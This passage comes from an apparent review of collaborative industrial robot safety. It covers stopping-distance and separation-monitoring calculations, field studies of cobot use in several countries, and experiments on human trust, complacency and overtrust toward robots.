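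The third assumption is that the robot stops as quickly as it did when someone last measured it. Heavier loads and worn brakes lengthen the stop, and dirt on a sensor makes its readings less certain. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes a case in which the required distance rises from 1.90 to 2.86 metres after the brakes weaken, the reaction slows by 60 milliseconds and the sensing errors grow by 10 centimetres. The brakes alone account for 0.70 metres of the increase. If a person is 2 metres away, the system still permits the robot to move because it compares the gap with the old figure. Regular tests of stopping times, which OSHA advises, would prevent this if the employer also updated the required distance.

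Loads could be a particular problem for learned policies. When a robot runs a fixed program, an engineer can measure how the arm stops with the heaviest part it will ever pick up. A robot that chooses what to pick up may have to brake with a load nobody has tested, unless something else limits the weight.

The calculation also changes if the robot can travel. The distance for a light curtain is normally calculated as if the danger stays in one place. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a walking robot can approach the curtain from the other side, so its speed has to be added to the person's. The 2024 edition of the placement standard includes a method for mobile machines when the person's direction of approach is unknown.

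### What stopping costs

Each time the robot stops, it loses time braking, waiting and getting back up to speed. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* argues that lower efficiency makes people less willing to accept shared workspaces.

In an extreme example, Parma and colleagues simulated a UR10e arm repeating a pick-and-place route for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, next to recorded movements of a person. An ordinary SSM controller assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second. Its settings limited the arm to 1.4 metres per second when the person was 2 metres away and 0.57 at 1 metre, and required a full stop at about half a metre. The arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps.

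They then tried a controller that used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how small the gap would become, through a control barrier function (a mathematical limit on the robot's commands). With this controller, the arm averaged 81% of its planned speed and completed 789 laps, but it reached only 93% of the points on its route, compared with 100% for the ordinary controller. The fivefold difference in speed doesn't by itself explain the nineteenfold difference in laps, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. The predictive controller is plausibly faster, but the size of its advantage probably depends heavily on how close the recorded person stayed to the robot.

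The gain in speed also reduced safety. In a test on a real arm, the arm sometimes kept moving towards the person after the gap had fallen below the minimum, because the person approached too fast for it to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin to address this, which would lose some of the extra output.

Most factories run the simpler kind of system. A supervisor who sees the arm stopped for much of a shift has a reason to shrink the protective zone or switch the monitoring off. Shrinking the zone is justified only if the robot also moves more slowly or brakes harder. If someone shrinks it without either change, the robot stops less often and looks more productive, and nobody notices that the zone is too small until someone walks in quickly.

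### Setting zones from where people stand

Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a research institute in Stuttgart, looked for a way to reduce unnecessary stops while still following the formula. Engineers normally set a protective zone for the worst case, before they know how people will move around the cell. The researchers mounted a depth camera in each of two working cells at two companies and recorded people's positions over several production shifts. Software estimated 18 points on each person's body, projected them onto the floor plan, and classified each person as working at the cell or passing by.

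In both cells, people spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the protective zone. The researchers calculated the highest robot speed that the formula allowed for each of several zone sizes, then replayed the recorded movements to count how many stops each zone would have caused. They recommended the zone with the lowest combined loss from stops and slower movement. The recorded positions only helped to choose between zones that all met the distance requirement, and did not shorten the distance required at a given speed.

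The best zone size depends on how many people pass by. The arm with the fast detector from the worked example can move at about 1.6 metres per second with a zone of 1.74 metres, and at about 1.3 with a zone of 1.44 metres. Suppose each stop takes 10 seconds and the arm is in motion for 30% of its cycle. Next to a busy aisle, the larger zone might cause 60 stops an hour and the smaller one 20. The larger zone would then reduce output by about 17% and the smaller one by 12%. In a quiet corner, with 15 stops an hour against 5, the larger zone would reduce output by only 4% and the smaller one by 8%.

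For one of the real cells, Bajrami and colleagues proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. They report that productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells during the test period. They call the results indicative, and confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing the robot speeds or stopping times. They describe each new zone as a proposal for a safety engineer to review, and report that the companies were reluctant to change zones that had already passed acceptance tests, so it's unclear whether the smaller zones were in use when the researchers measured the gain. There was also no comparison cell, so some other change during those weeks could explain part of the 9%.

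The researchers kept the camera out of the safety system, so it could not stop or start the robot. They argue that a camera error could therefore make the recommendation worse but not the cell less safe. That is true as long as the engineer checks each proposal against measured stopping distances. If the engineer accepted a proposal because the heat map looked convincing, the camera's errors would enter the risk assessment.

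A few shifts of recordings may also miss the people most at risk. In the accident reports, many of those hurt were clearing faults or checking repairs, and recordings from a week without a breakdown would show nobody in the places where technicians have to kneel to do this work. Stops are unlikely to disrupt much work in an area that looks empty in the recordings, but the sensors still have to cover it.

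Companies were slow to adopt even the well-documented version of this idea. The researchers could not find any test sites beyond the first two. Firms worried about filming their employees, and changing an approved zone meant repeating the risk assessment. In a 2025 survey of German integrators cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 66% said safety data would help with risk assessments, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the best time to use such data is before a cell goes into operation.

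That timing would avoid a second approval, but a new cell has no recordings of its own. The researchers found that traffic differed noticeably between cells of similar size and equipment, so data from one cell may not suit another. Reluctance to change an approved zone helps prevent careless changes, but it also leaves outdated zones in place after a company moves an aisle or adds a second workstation.

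## Observations and interviews at sites that use cobots

Contact and separation tests show how a cobot behaves under known conditions, but to learn what happens after months of ordinary use, researchers have to visit workplaces or talk to the people there. *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry* (Haghighi, Cheraghi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 532 journal articles on industrial cobots up to the end of 2022. The studies of working sites are small, however, and employers influenced what the researchers saw.

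Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, studied three American plants that used Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen for a face. The study draws on seven days that Sauppé spent on site and interviews with six managers, eight maintenance workers and three operators. In a larger study from the Netherlands, *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces*, Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 managers and 20 operators at 15 manufacturers with roughly 7 to 140 employees.

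The Dutch firms qualified only if they had used a cobot in production for at least six months, which left out any firm that had given up on one sooner. Their managers introduced the researchers to the operators. In Australia, Amin and colleagues interviewed 15 people. Only one was an operator in advanced manufacturing, and several others had recommended that person as a model example. The pandemic prevented the planned site visits, and interviewees worried that describing incidents would implicate them or their employers. All this probably makes the sites look better than average, so problems found there are likely to exist elsewhere too, but their good practices may be rare.

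### Working near a cobot, but rarely with it

At the Dutch firms, six cobots welded and four loaded machines. The others greased, inspected, drilled, packed or assembled parts. At every firm, an operator put the parts in fixed positions, wrote or selected a program, started the cobot and did something else while it ran for between five minutes and ten hours. Some operators prepared the cobot before going home and let it work into the evening or night.

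Cheon, Schneiders and Skov (2022), in *Working with Bounded Collaboration*, found much the same in Denmark. They visited two manufacturers, interviewed 14 people and read 115 customer stories from the websites of two robot makers. At one manufacturer, a welder clamps metal profiles to a table, steps behind a curtain about three metres from the robot and starts it from a tablet. She waits there for about a minute, then comes back to unload. A project engineer at the other manufacturer said most installations had turned out to be stand-alone robots doing work that an ordinary industrial robot could have done. A manager at a cobot maker said most customers understand a collaborative robot as one without a fence.

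*Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with nine manufacturing experts, who said that workers in most cobot applications did little more than press start and stop buttons. Companies seldom moved their cobots between tasks, and the experts thought that closer collaboration would require traditional robotics skills.

*Collaborative robot lifting parts in an automotive and industrial supplier (ID1)*, a 2023 case study for the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes a cobot at a Slovenian car parts supplier. The cobot picks up parts weighing 2.5 to 3.5 kilograms and holds each one still while a worker inspects it. If the part is good, the worker directs the cobot to put it on a pallet. The cobot makes 600 to 700 lifts a day, which would be one every 41 to 48 seconds in a single eight-hour shift.

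The company had to run this cobot below its full speed to meet the contact limits. The arm picks up parts at a height of one metre. At that height it could hit a short worker on a more sensitive part of the body than a tall worker, so the company chose a speed that would protect shorter workers. Testing and paperwork also took longer than for a fully automated cell. Most of the company's future projects are fenced cells, because they are easier and cheaper to set up. The safety rules for close work may be one reason it is uncommon.

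None of these studies measured how many hours people spend within a cobot's reach, so they can't be used to calculate injury rates per hour of exposure. They do suggest that the absence of investigated cobot injuries may be partly because many cobots have nobody next to them for most of the day. If so, that absence is weak evidence about the safety of jobs like the one in Slovenia.

People do approach the other cobots when something goes wrong, and they can do so without opening a fence. The Danish project engineer said an operator can clear a cobot's fault in 20 seconds, compared with two minutes for a robot whose safety zone has to be opened and restarted. But many people in the accident reports were clearing faults when a robot hit them, and without a gate, the cobot's own safety functions are the only automatic protection.

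### From fear to familiarity

When the Slovenian company announced its cobot, some workers were afraid of it and many worried about their jobs. Training helped, but the people interviewed for EU-OSHA thought using the cobot had helped most, and they said nobody feared it any longer. The company had gathered workers' opinions only in informal conversations, where workers might hesitate to admit fear. Its engineers suspected that switching between more small tasks had increased the overall workload.

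In *Deploying Robots in a Production Environment*, by Wurhofer and colleagues, ten workers at a semiconductor factory described what they had expected before the robots came, how they got used to them, and what working with them was like afterwards. Their accounts differed between these phases in how useful they found the robots, how they felt about them, and how they saw the organisation of work and their relations with colleagues. An interview in the first month may therefore be a poor guide to their experience over the following year. Cheon, Schneiders and colleagues (2022) also studied gradual effects in *Robots as a Place for Socializing*, using 14 interviews with six cobot operators at one Danish manufacturer.

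The American plants had owned their Baxter robots for four to eight months when Sauppé visited. Operators called the robot a friend or a work partner, and at one plant it wore a wig and a jester's hat. Maintenance workers and managers, who had struggled to get it working reliably, saw it as error-prone equipment.

Some workers said that Baxter's humanlike shape and the eyes on its screen made them feel safe near it. The eyes follow the path of the arms, which helps new employees see where an arm is likely to go. However, the eyes are only graphics, and the robot does not see with them. One maintenance worker said they made Baxter "seem smart". Sauppé and Mutlu warn that designers should match how safe a robot seems to how safe it is.

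The Dutch study found that familiarity also led people to check less. In nine of the 15 firms, operators became less aware of what the cobot was doing. They stayed for the first few parts, left once these looked right, and over time came back less often or inspected fewer parts. A welding operator said people were less alert because "you rely on the fact that the cobot is safer".

In the other six firms, operators kept checking as often as before. Some had to finish every part by hand or followed a company rule on inspection. Others worked within sight or earshot of the cobot, or walked past regularly because they considered its program unstable. Operators at seven firms also had some reservations about trusting the cobot, mostly because they had seen robots go wrong.

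These checks were mainly about product quality, and an operator who has left the area cannot be hit, so leaving may reduce injuries. But it also means the operator is no longer watching out for anyone else who comes near, such as a cleaner. In five firms, the cobot regularly stood idle because the operator noticed too late that it had stopped. An operator who takes an hour to notice that an arm has stopped would probably take as long to notice that it was moving dangerously.

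### Who changes the robot after installation

Sites differ widely in who may change a cobot's program. In the Dutch firms, 15 of the 20 operators said they programmed the cobot themselves. In the American plants, maintenance staff did the programming, while operators reset the robot and dealt with common errors. The Slovenian company lets only experts change the program, because the arm's path keeps it out of the worker's way and a small change could undo that.

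Operators can control a cobot by pausing it, setting its speed, deciding which tasks it does or changing its program, according to *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen, 2025). In the study's laboratory simulation, 40 students assembled keyboards by hand and then with a cobot, and different groups had different amounts of control. Most students used their control over speed and tasks. Many became more productive and found the work more motivating, but production was often less reliable and the researchers saw more psychological safety risks.

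Some of these choices affect physical safety more than others. When an operator adjusts the speed, the robot stays within any limit that the safety controller enforces, but a new program or a heavier part can make that limit too high.

The best evidence on whether anyone repeats the risk assessment comes from Slovenia and Australia. The Slovenian company repeats it regularly and logs error messages. Because its first cobot had been a success, the company also planned to reduce special inspections to those that were necessary. It tells operators about a change in the robot's task at least one shift in advance, but not about software changes, which it says do not affect them.

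The Australian interviews describe much looser practice. Some users developed new tasks without a risk assessment or advice from an integrator. One fixed a power drill to the arm with plastic ties and later realised that nobody could have switched the drill off immediately in an emergency. Others bought grippers made for industrial robots because cobot grippers cost more. A supplier said that such a gripper would hurt anyone who put a finger in it.

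Users also rarely tested a new task before running it in full. Many relied on computer simulations, which treat the tool as a motionless object and do not show where debris will fly. One interviewee described a better procedure: simulate the task, run the arm without the tool, attach the tool switched off, switch it on, add the material, and only then let a person work alongside the robot.

According to Amin and colleagues, part of the problem is that users misunderstand what the supplier has checked. Suppliers vouch for the arm, its controller, the cable between them and the handheld control panel. Adding a tool turns these parts into a complete machine, which someone then has to assess. Users can buy a cobot and change its tool without consulting an integrator, and many did not know the difference between the parts and the complete machine. One executive considering buying cobots said there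 was no need to worry about the risks.

Interviews with 15 people cannot show how common these problems are. But most of the interviewees were enthusiastic about cobots, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

### Bypassed safeguards

Some of the Australian interviewees said that users switch off or work around safety measures to keep production going, raise output or find a fault. An integrator also said that operators who feared for their jobs sometimes sabotaged cobots. The interviews do not show how often either happens. The German accident insurers studied bypassed protective devices in 2006, but such surveys mostly cover machines in general, so their rates would not show how often people bypass the safeguards on cobots.

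A cobot often has no gate, which removes one of the usual temptations to bypass safeguards, but its speed limits and sensor fields slow production, which creates another. The Slovenian interviewees complained that the rules were outdated and reduced efficiency without necessarily making the work safer. Their company kept to the limits anyway, but a company with the same opinion and a tighter production target might not.

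Inspectors can look for bypassed safeguards, but most of the changes in these studies were ordinary decisions that nobody would have thought affected safety.

### How small changes add up

The table lists changes from the Dutch, Slovenian and Australian studies. The effects on oversight are inferences, and no single site is known to have made all of them.

| Change | Reason | Effect on oversight | Where |
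|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a few parts a day instead of all of them | The cobot has been accurate for weeks | The worker notices faults later | Netherlands |
| Fitting a cheaper gripper | Cobot grippers are expensive | The old contact test no longer applies | Australia |
| Putting off a software update | Updates can reset the arm's calibration | Known faults may stay in the software | Australia |
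| Teaching new staff on the job | Formal training costs time, and staff leave | New workers may not know what the assessment assumed | Australia |
| Cutting back special inspections | The first installation went well | Specialists see the cell less often | Slovenia (planned) |

Each decision to change the cell is easy to defend because the person making it compares the cell with how it was yesterday, when it was working well, rather than with how it was when its risks were assessed. Suppose each small change has a 95% chance of leaving the risk assessment valid, independently of the others. After 20 changes, fewer than two a month for a year, the chance that the assessment is still valid is 36%.

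Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A slightly heavier part may be safe if the worker's hand is free to move, and a shelf near the arm may be safe if the part is light, but together they could cause the arm to trap a hand against the shelf with too much force. The operator might know about the shelf and the programmer about the part, while the engineer who wrote the risk assessment knows about neither.

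One of the American plants moved Baxter from the assembly line to a separate area so that maintenance staff could train it for a new packing task. Retraining the robot away from production makes a new assessment easier because it groups many small changes into one visible event, after which someone can check the whole cell.

The Dutch firms faced a different obstacle to change. Reprogramming took a long time and often required new moulds or fixtures. Six of them used their cobot for only one to three types of product, and a manager at another firm said it was often not worth adding more. This inflexibility disappoints buyers, but it also keeps the cell close to the one covered by the risk assessment. A robot that follows plain-language instructions could take on a new task in seconds. No one would have to edit a program or build a fixture, so there would be no obvious moment to ask whether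 the risk assessment still applied.

### What workers catch

Workers also correct problems. At the American plants, many operators could not watch Baxter while doing their own work, so they learned to monitor it by sound. Silence could mean the whole cell had stopped, and the noise of a misplaced part could mean one machine had failed while Baxter kept working. "I mostly listen," one operator said. Another had learned to anticipate problems. Operators also suggested improvements to the program and the cell layout, and one told maintenance staff that Baxter was not searching for parts well.

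Other studies support the view that cobots can make workers more capable. In the Netherlands, 14 of 17 operators said they solved more problems than they had in manual work, largely because the cobot caused more technical faults. In Slovenia, workers asked to learn how to fix errors, and the company created a course that qualified some of them to check the cobot. The company also has an online system for reporting accidents and near misses, and the interviewees knew of none that involved the cobot. Pietrykowski and Folster (2019), in *Boundary Crossings*, compared three car industry suppliers and found that cobots took over some of the workers' tasks but could also enhance or expand what workers were able to decide and do. The results depended partly on how each workplace was organised.

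This is good evidence that workers notice faults that interrupt production, but weaker evidence that they notice when a safety margin has shrunk. Workers can hear a dropped tube, but an arm that would press a hand 20% harder than in the contact test sounds the same as before. Listening also works best when the robot repeats a regular cycle. If a learned policy varied its movements from one part to the next, an unusual sound would be harder to recognise.

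A worker's improvement to the cell can also add a hazard. Moving a tray closer to the arm, for example, may save the worker from stretching but create a place where the arm can trap a hand. At the American plants, such suggestions went to the maintenance staff who programmed the robot, so at least one other person had to think about them. Most of the Dutch operators could change the program themselves, which is faster but may leave nobody else to spot the hazard.

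## Questionnaires and experiments on trust and attention

At nine of the 15 Dutch firms, operators became less aware of what their cobot was doing as they came to rely on it. Interviews cannot show whether these operators also missed more faults, and employers rarely plant faults in their own production to test this. Psychologists can plant faults in laboratory experiments, where they measure three things that people tend to group together as trust.

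Trust in the narrow sense is an attitude, so researchers ask people about it. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving a cobot to run alone for an hour. Attention is what a person notices. A worker may distrust a cobot and still stand next to it all day because the job requires it. Someone who glances at an arm every minute may still not notice that it is holding the wrong part.

Overtrust is relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, for example by following a guide robot that has just got lost. Complacency is checking a machine less because it has usually been right, as when an inspector looks less carefully at parts that a reliable robot has already checked. Habituation is reacting less to a hazard or warning after meeting it many times without harm. Scraps of plastic frequently set off the alarm on the driverless forklifts in Washington State, and people tend to stop noticing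 alarms like that, although nobody tested whether the workers there had. Accident reports rarely show which of these happened, even when they are as detailed as the one on the employee who watched two safe cycles before stepping into a robot's pod.

### What the questionnaires measure

In his doctoral thesis at Cranfield University in England, *The development of a human factors tool for the successful implementation*, Charalambous (2014) developed a trust questionnaire specifically for industrial robots. He collected people's accounts of working with a robot and turned them into 24 statements. Then 155 staff and students at two universities did a short job with one of three robots and rated each statement from 1 to 5. Two of the robots held a plastic pipe while the participant attached a fitting to each end. The third, an arm built to lift up to 200 kilograms, put down an aircraft component,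 and the participant walked up and secured it with two pins.

Statistical analysis reduced the 24 statements to ten. Four are about safety, such as "I felt safe interacting with the robot", four are about the reliability of the robot and its gripper, and two are about how it moves. Charalambous used Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is the usual minimum, to check whether people answered related statements similarly. The safety statements scored 0.80 and the reliability statements 0.71, but the two on movement scored only 0.61.

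Total scores can range from 10 to 50. The average was 42.0 for an arm that could lift 45 kilograms, 41.1 for a two-armed robot that could lift 20, and 41.1 for the one that could lift 200. After a few minutes with a robot, people gave almost the same score to machines of very different strength. This may have been reasonable, since a laser scanner would stop each robot if anyone entered its zone while it was moving. But participants knew about the scanner only from the experimenter, and they would probably have given the same scores if it had been faulty.

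Charalambous also tried the ten statements on three people who had experience with collaborative robots or automated manufacturing. Their average total, 40.7, was close to those in the three experiments, but they rated "I felt safe interacting with the robot" 3.0 on average, compared with 4.0 to 4.4 in the experiments. Three people are too few to prove anything, but the difference is a reason not to assume that students feel the same as people with experience of such machines.

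Leichtmann, Hartung and colleagues (2023), in *New Short Scale to Measure Workers' Attitudes Toward the Implementation of Cooperative*, asked more broadly how workers feel about a mobile robot their employer might bring in. They surveyed 355 German manufacturing workers online and 201 at four companies in Bavaria, and cut 57 statements to 12. These cover feelings and intentions, beliefs about the work itself, and beliefs about social consequences such as job losses. On a scale from 1 to 5, workers were slightly positive about the effect on their tasks (3.47) and slightly negative about the social consequences (2.80).

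Workers who expected to have control over the robot had more positive attitudes (correlations of 0.50 to 0.59), while those who feared for their jobs had more negative ones (−0.22 to −0.44). A low score may therefore reflect fear of losing a job more than fear of being hit by the robot. An employer could raise the scores by promising not to dismiss anyone, but this would not make the robot any safer.

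The Bavarian companies had not yet introduced the robot, and 74% of the workers surveyed there had never worked with any robot. Their answers show what they expected, and Leichtmann and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether these attitudes affect behaviour. The Cranfield experiments also provide little evidence on this, because participants followed a script and had little opportunity to rely on the robot more or less than the script required.

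### Do people act on what they say?

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, compared how much people said they trusted a robot with whether they chose to use it. They recruited 235 people online to find their way out of a virtual maze in two rounds, with an optional robot guide. The robot either led them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner where there was no exit. Self-reported trust was 53% lower when the robot had guided people badly, and it correlated strongly (0.745) with whether they chose to use the robot.

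The survey is good evidence that trust can follow a machine's performance, although it asked people about a choice they had already made, and they may have adjusted their answers to fit it. After pilot tests, the researchers dropped other failures they had planned because participants took too long to realise that anything was wrong. When the robot searched everywhere except near the exit, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When it kept driving into a wall, participants did not understand that it had failed.

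Trust fell after failures that people could recognise. Workers can see how well a cobot handles parts and adjust their trust to match, but they get no such signal when the safety margin shrinks.

Robinette and other colleagues got a very different result when they staged a fire in a real building. In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led volunteers to a conference room. Sometimes it first took them to the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. All 26 participants in the main experiment, half of whom had seen the robot perform badly a few minutes earlier, followed it to an exit at the back instead of leaving through the marked door they had entered through.

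Smaller follow-up tests brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them students. People doubted the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers think the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, lists other explanations they considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought the experiment required it. A participant who follows a robot out of politeness relies on it without necessarily trusting it, so the result is stronger evidence about reliance than about trust.

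The maze and fire experiments differed in too many ways to show why their results diverged. People's willingness to follow a robot does seem robust, however. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people in various conditions, and 95% followed a robot towards a distant, less familiar exit. But following it was not necessarily a mistake, so this is weaker evidence of overtrust.

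None of these robots was an arm that could hit someone, and cobots do not tell people where to go. The closest parallel is probably a technician clearing a fault while production is held up. The technician may know that the arm malfunctioned that morning and reach in anyway because everything seems under control. The fire experiment makes this more plausible but did not test it.

### When a robot has checked first

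The best experiment on complacency in factory-like work is in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023). Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The software blurred each image except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

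About half of the students worked alone. The others received images on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. Before they started, they saw the arm hold a webcam over some boards, and they could hear it moving while they worked. The arm inspected nothing, and the researchers had decided where the marks would go. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images. In the last 80, five of the 24 defects were unmarked.

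Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students who worked after the robot found 3.30 and so missed more than twice as many. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, took the same time and said they had put in a lot of effort, so a supervisor watching them would have seen two equally careful groups.

The statistical evidence is fairly weak. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029, which fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.07. They had predicted the direction of the effect, so a one-sided test is defensible, but five missed defects per person is little data. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and another colleague, in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, found no difference in output between working alone and working with a robot. People who worked with the robot showed only a tendency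 to report less effort.

Cymek and colleagues interpret their result as possible social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. Complacency would explain it equally well, because the robot had been right on 240 images in a row before its first mistake. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the robot make an obvious mistake early on. Complacency should then shrink, whereas loafing might continue because the task would still be shared.

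The students and the robot together still found more defects than students working alone. In the last 80 images, the robot correctly marked 19 of the 24 defects and the students found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 22 if nobody removed a correct mark. Students working alone found about 80% of the defects over the whole experiment, which would be about 19 of 24.

An engineer who calculated the benefit of adding a human check in advance would overestimate it. Over the whole session, the robot missed 5.2% of the defects. Students working alone missed 15% of the five critical ones. If the two checks were independent, 0.8% of the defects would get past both. But students who worked after the robot missed 34% of the critical defects, so the figure is 1.8%. A risk assessment could contain the same error if it assumes a worker will catch whatever the safety functions miss. The worker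 may watch less closely because the safety functions are good. However, a missed soldering fault does not hurt the inspector, and people have more reason to watch an arm that could hit them.

### After a failure

If complacency builds up while a machine works well, a failure should reduce it. *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures* (Glawe, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much trust people lose when a cobot fails. The 39 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and pulled a lever to make a cobot fetch packages from a warehouse shelf. Each did two runs that went well and four in which the cobot failed, either mildly (its gripper did not work) or severely (it knocked over another shelf). After half of the failures, a screen explained what had gone wrong and what to do next.

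Average trust was 4.04 on a scale from 1 to 6 after the good runs and 2.71 after the failures. The table shows the average for each kind of failure.

| Failure | No explanation | Explanation on a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper does not work | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| Cobot knocks over a shelf | 2.35 | 2.76 |

The explanations restored just under a fifth of the lost trust. People's sense of autonomy (how far they felt they were acting by their own choice) also fell, from 4.34 to 3.55. The explanations improved it somewhat. The severity of the failure made no significant difference.

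Without an explanation, the two trust ratings differed by only 0.44 points, even though a falling shelf could kill someone and a faulty gripper is just a nuisance. Trust scores of this kind mix how useful a machine seems with how dangerous it seems. The cobot also failed in four of six runs, which no factory would tolerate for long, so the experiment shows little about the effect of one failure in a month of good work. Participants were instructed to use the cobot every time, so the researchers could not measure whether people who trusted it less also relied on it less.

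Restoring trust is also not obviously good. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot's directions contradicted the movement of the crowd. Even explanations with no useful information made people more likely to follow the robot. After a cobot failure, a message that lists what to check before restarting helps safety, but one that only reassures the worker may raise trust in a machine that nobody has repaired.

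People also react to robots in ways they don't choose. Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, recorded the heart-rate variability of 80 engineering students while they worked with a cobot. Heart-rate variability is the variation in time between heartbeats, which changes under stress. In one task, the student and the cobot took turns stacking wooden blocks. In the other, they guided a ball along a path at the same time, with the cobot pulling on a string.

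The researchers introduced three kinds of error, in which the cobot stopped with a fault, gave late or contradictory information, or made a safe but unexpected movement. Unexpected movements caused the largest increase in stress and the largest drop in how safe students felt. Stops mainly made the cobot seem less reliable, and the bodily reaction to them lasted longer. The paper calls these results preliminary and gives no numbers, so the size of the differences is unknown. The stress readings are also ambiguous, because instructions projected onto the workspace produced signs of arousal too, even though students rated them highly and worked faster with them in the ball task.

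Students were fastest at the block task without any extra cues, so a company with a simple application has a reason to switch them off. The cues helped most in the closer task, and they helped students regain trust after errors.

Biton and colleagues leave longer-term changes to future work, so it is unclear whether the reaction to an unexpected movement fades. This matters for robots that run learned policies, because their movements may vary from one cycle to the next. If the reaction fades, workers who have seen hundreds of harmless surprises may not step back from a dangerous one, but if it persists, they may spend their shifts under stress.

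### Too little trust

Low trust in robots can also cause harm, although many of these findings could be taken as a reason to keep workers suspicious. Glawe and colleagues point out that both misusing cobots and not using them can make workers less safe. A worker who distrusted the Slovenian cobot and did its lifting by hand, for example, would move between 1.5 and 2.5 tonnes a day. Overexertion was a common cause of the Ohio claims, so a worker who avoided a small risk of collision by doing that much lifting could easily end up less safe.

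Distrust may also make people hesitate near a moving arm or stop it unnecessarily, which adds to the pressure to loosen the safety settings. This is plausible but has little direct support, because neither Glawe nor Biton and their colleagues counted unsafe acts or injuries.

People's trust in a robot should match its reliability. The maze experiment suggests that people can manage this when the robot's failures are visible. Robinette and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 11 studies, in which a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust, but the correlation was only 0.34, so other factors matter too.

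Workers whose trust matches a cobot's reliability may still not pay attention. Suppose a cobot makes one dangerous movement in 10,000 cycles and completes 650 cycles a day. Such a movement would happen about once every 15 working days. A worker who expected each cycle to be safe would be right 99.99% of the time, but would have little reason to be watching when the dangerous one came. For rare failures, relying on a speed limit or a separation distance is therefore safer than relying on the worker's judgement, even when that judgement is accurate.

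### From students to factory workers

All of these experiments were short. The circuit-board task took about 90 minutes, and the participants in Glawe's study did six runs. Most participants were students, and nobody was in real danger. The results may still be informative about factories, but the error in applying them there probably runs in different directions for different experiments.

The mock fire experiment probably overstates how much people overtrust robots. Participants could assume that a university would not put them in real danger, so following the robot seemed safe. A worker who has seen a robot arm swing the wrong way has more reason to be wary, because the next swing could break a wrist.

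The circuit-board experiment may well understate complacency. People tend to try harder when they know researchers are studying them, so Cymek and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger in the field. Their students also had only about an hour to get used to a robot that made no mistakes, whereas an operator may have had a year. On the other hand, professional inspectors are better at finding defects and may lose their jobs if they miss too many. In an interview for Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek called the laboratory setting the main limitation and said that researchers need to test skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

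Participants' age and background also matter. In Bavaria and in the online survey, workers who already used a robot had somewhat more positive attitudes than those who did not. That could be because experience reassures people, or because companies with good working conditions buy more robots. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations, and Glawe and colleagues recommend following people for longer.

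A useful study would follow cobot operators for several months and measure what they notice as well as asking how they feel. Researchers could plant harmless faults at random times, such as a part of the wrong colour or a warning light that stays off, and record how long each operator takes to react. If the typical reaction time rose from one minute in the first month to ten minutes in the sixth, that would be better evidence of complacency than a trust score. Workers would have to consent, and they might reasonably worry that managers would use the results against them.

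### What comes from aviation

The theory that people stop taking in what they look at comes from research on other kinds of automation. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which most pilots looked at the cockpit display that shows the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for that part of the flight. In a 2012 experiment with an automated assistant, people opened the information they needed to detect an error but missed the error, and afterwards they did not know what the information had been.

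These findings fit the circuit-board results, since the students uncovered the areas with defects and still missed them. But Cymek and colleagues did not measure mental effort, and they suggest that future studies do so by recording brain activity. Their experiment directly supports the claim that people find fewer defects after a reliable robot has checked, while the explanation that people look without taking in what they see comes from other studies.

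The comparison with pilots is limited because monitoring instruments is a central part of a pilot's job, whereas a cobot operator usually has other work to do and may not look at the arm at all. Pilots also train for rare failures in simulators. An operator who learned the job from a colleague may never have seen the arm do anything dangerous, and so may not recognise the early signs of danger. But a moving arm is easier to notice than a small change on a display.

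Overtrust has more direct support, because people followed a robot that had just performed badly. However, those robots were guides, and the experiments do not show that people stand too close to an arm they have reason to doubt. The evidence is weakest for habituation, the idea that people get used to robots and stop being careful. Biton and colleagues show that unexpected movements cause a bodily reaction, but they did not test whether it fades. The main support for habituation is still OSHA's warning about over-familiarity and what workers say in interviews.

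## Tests of learned policies under a separate safety layer

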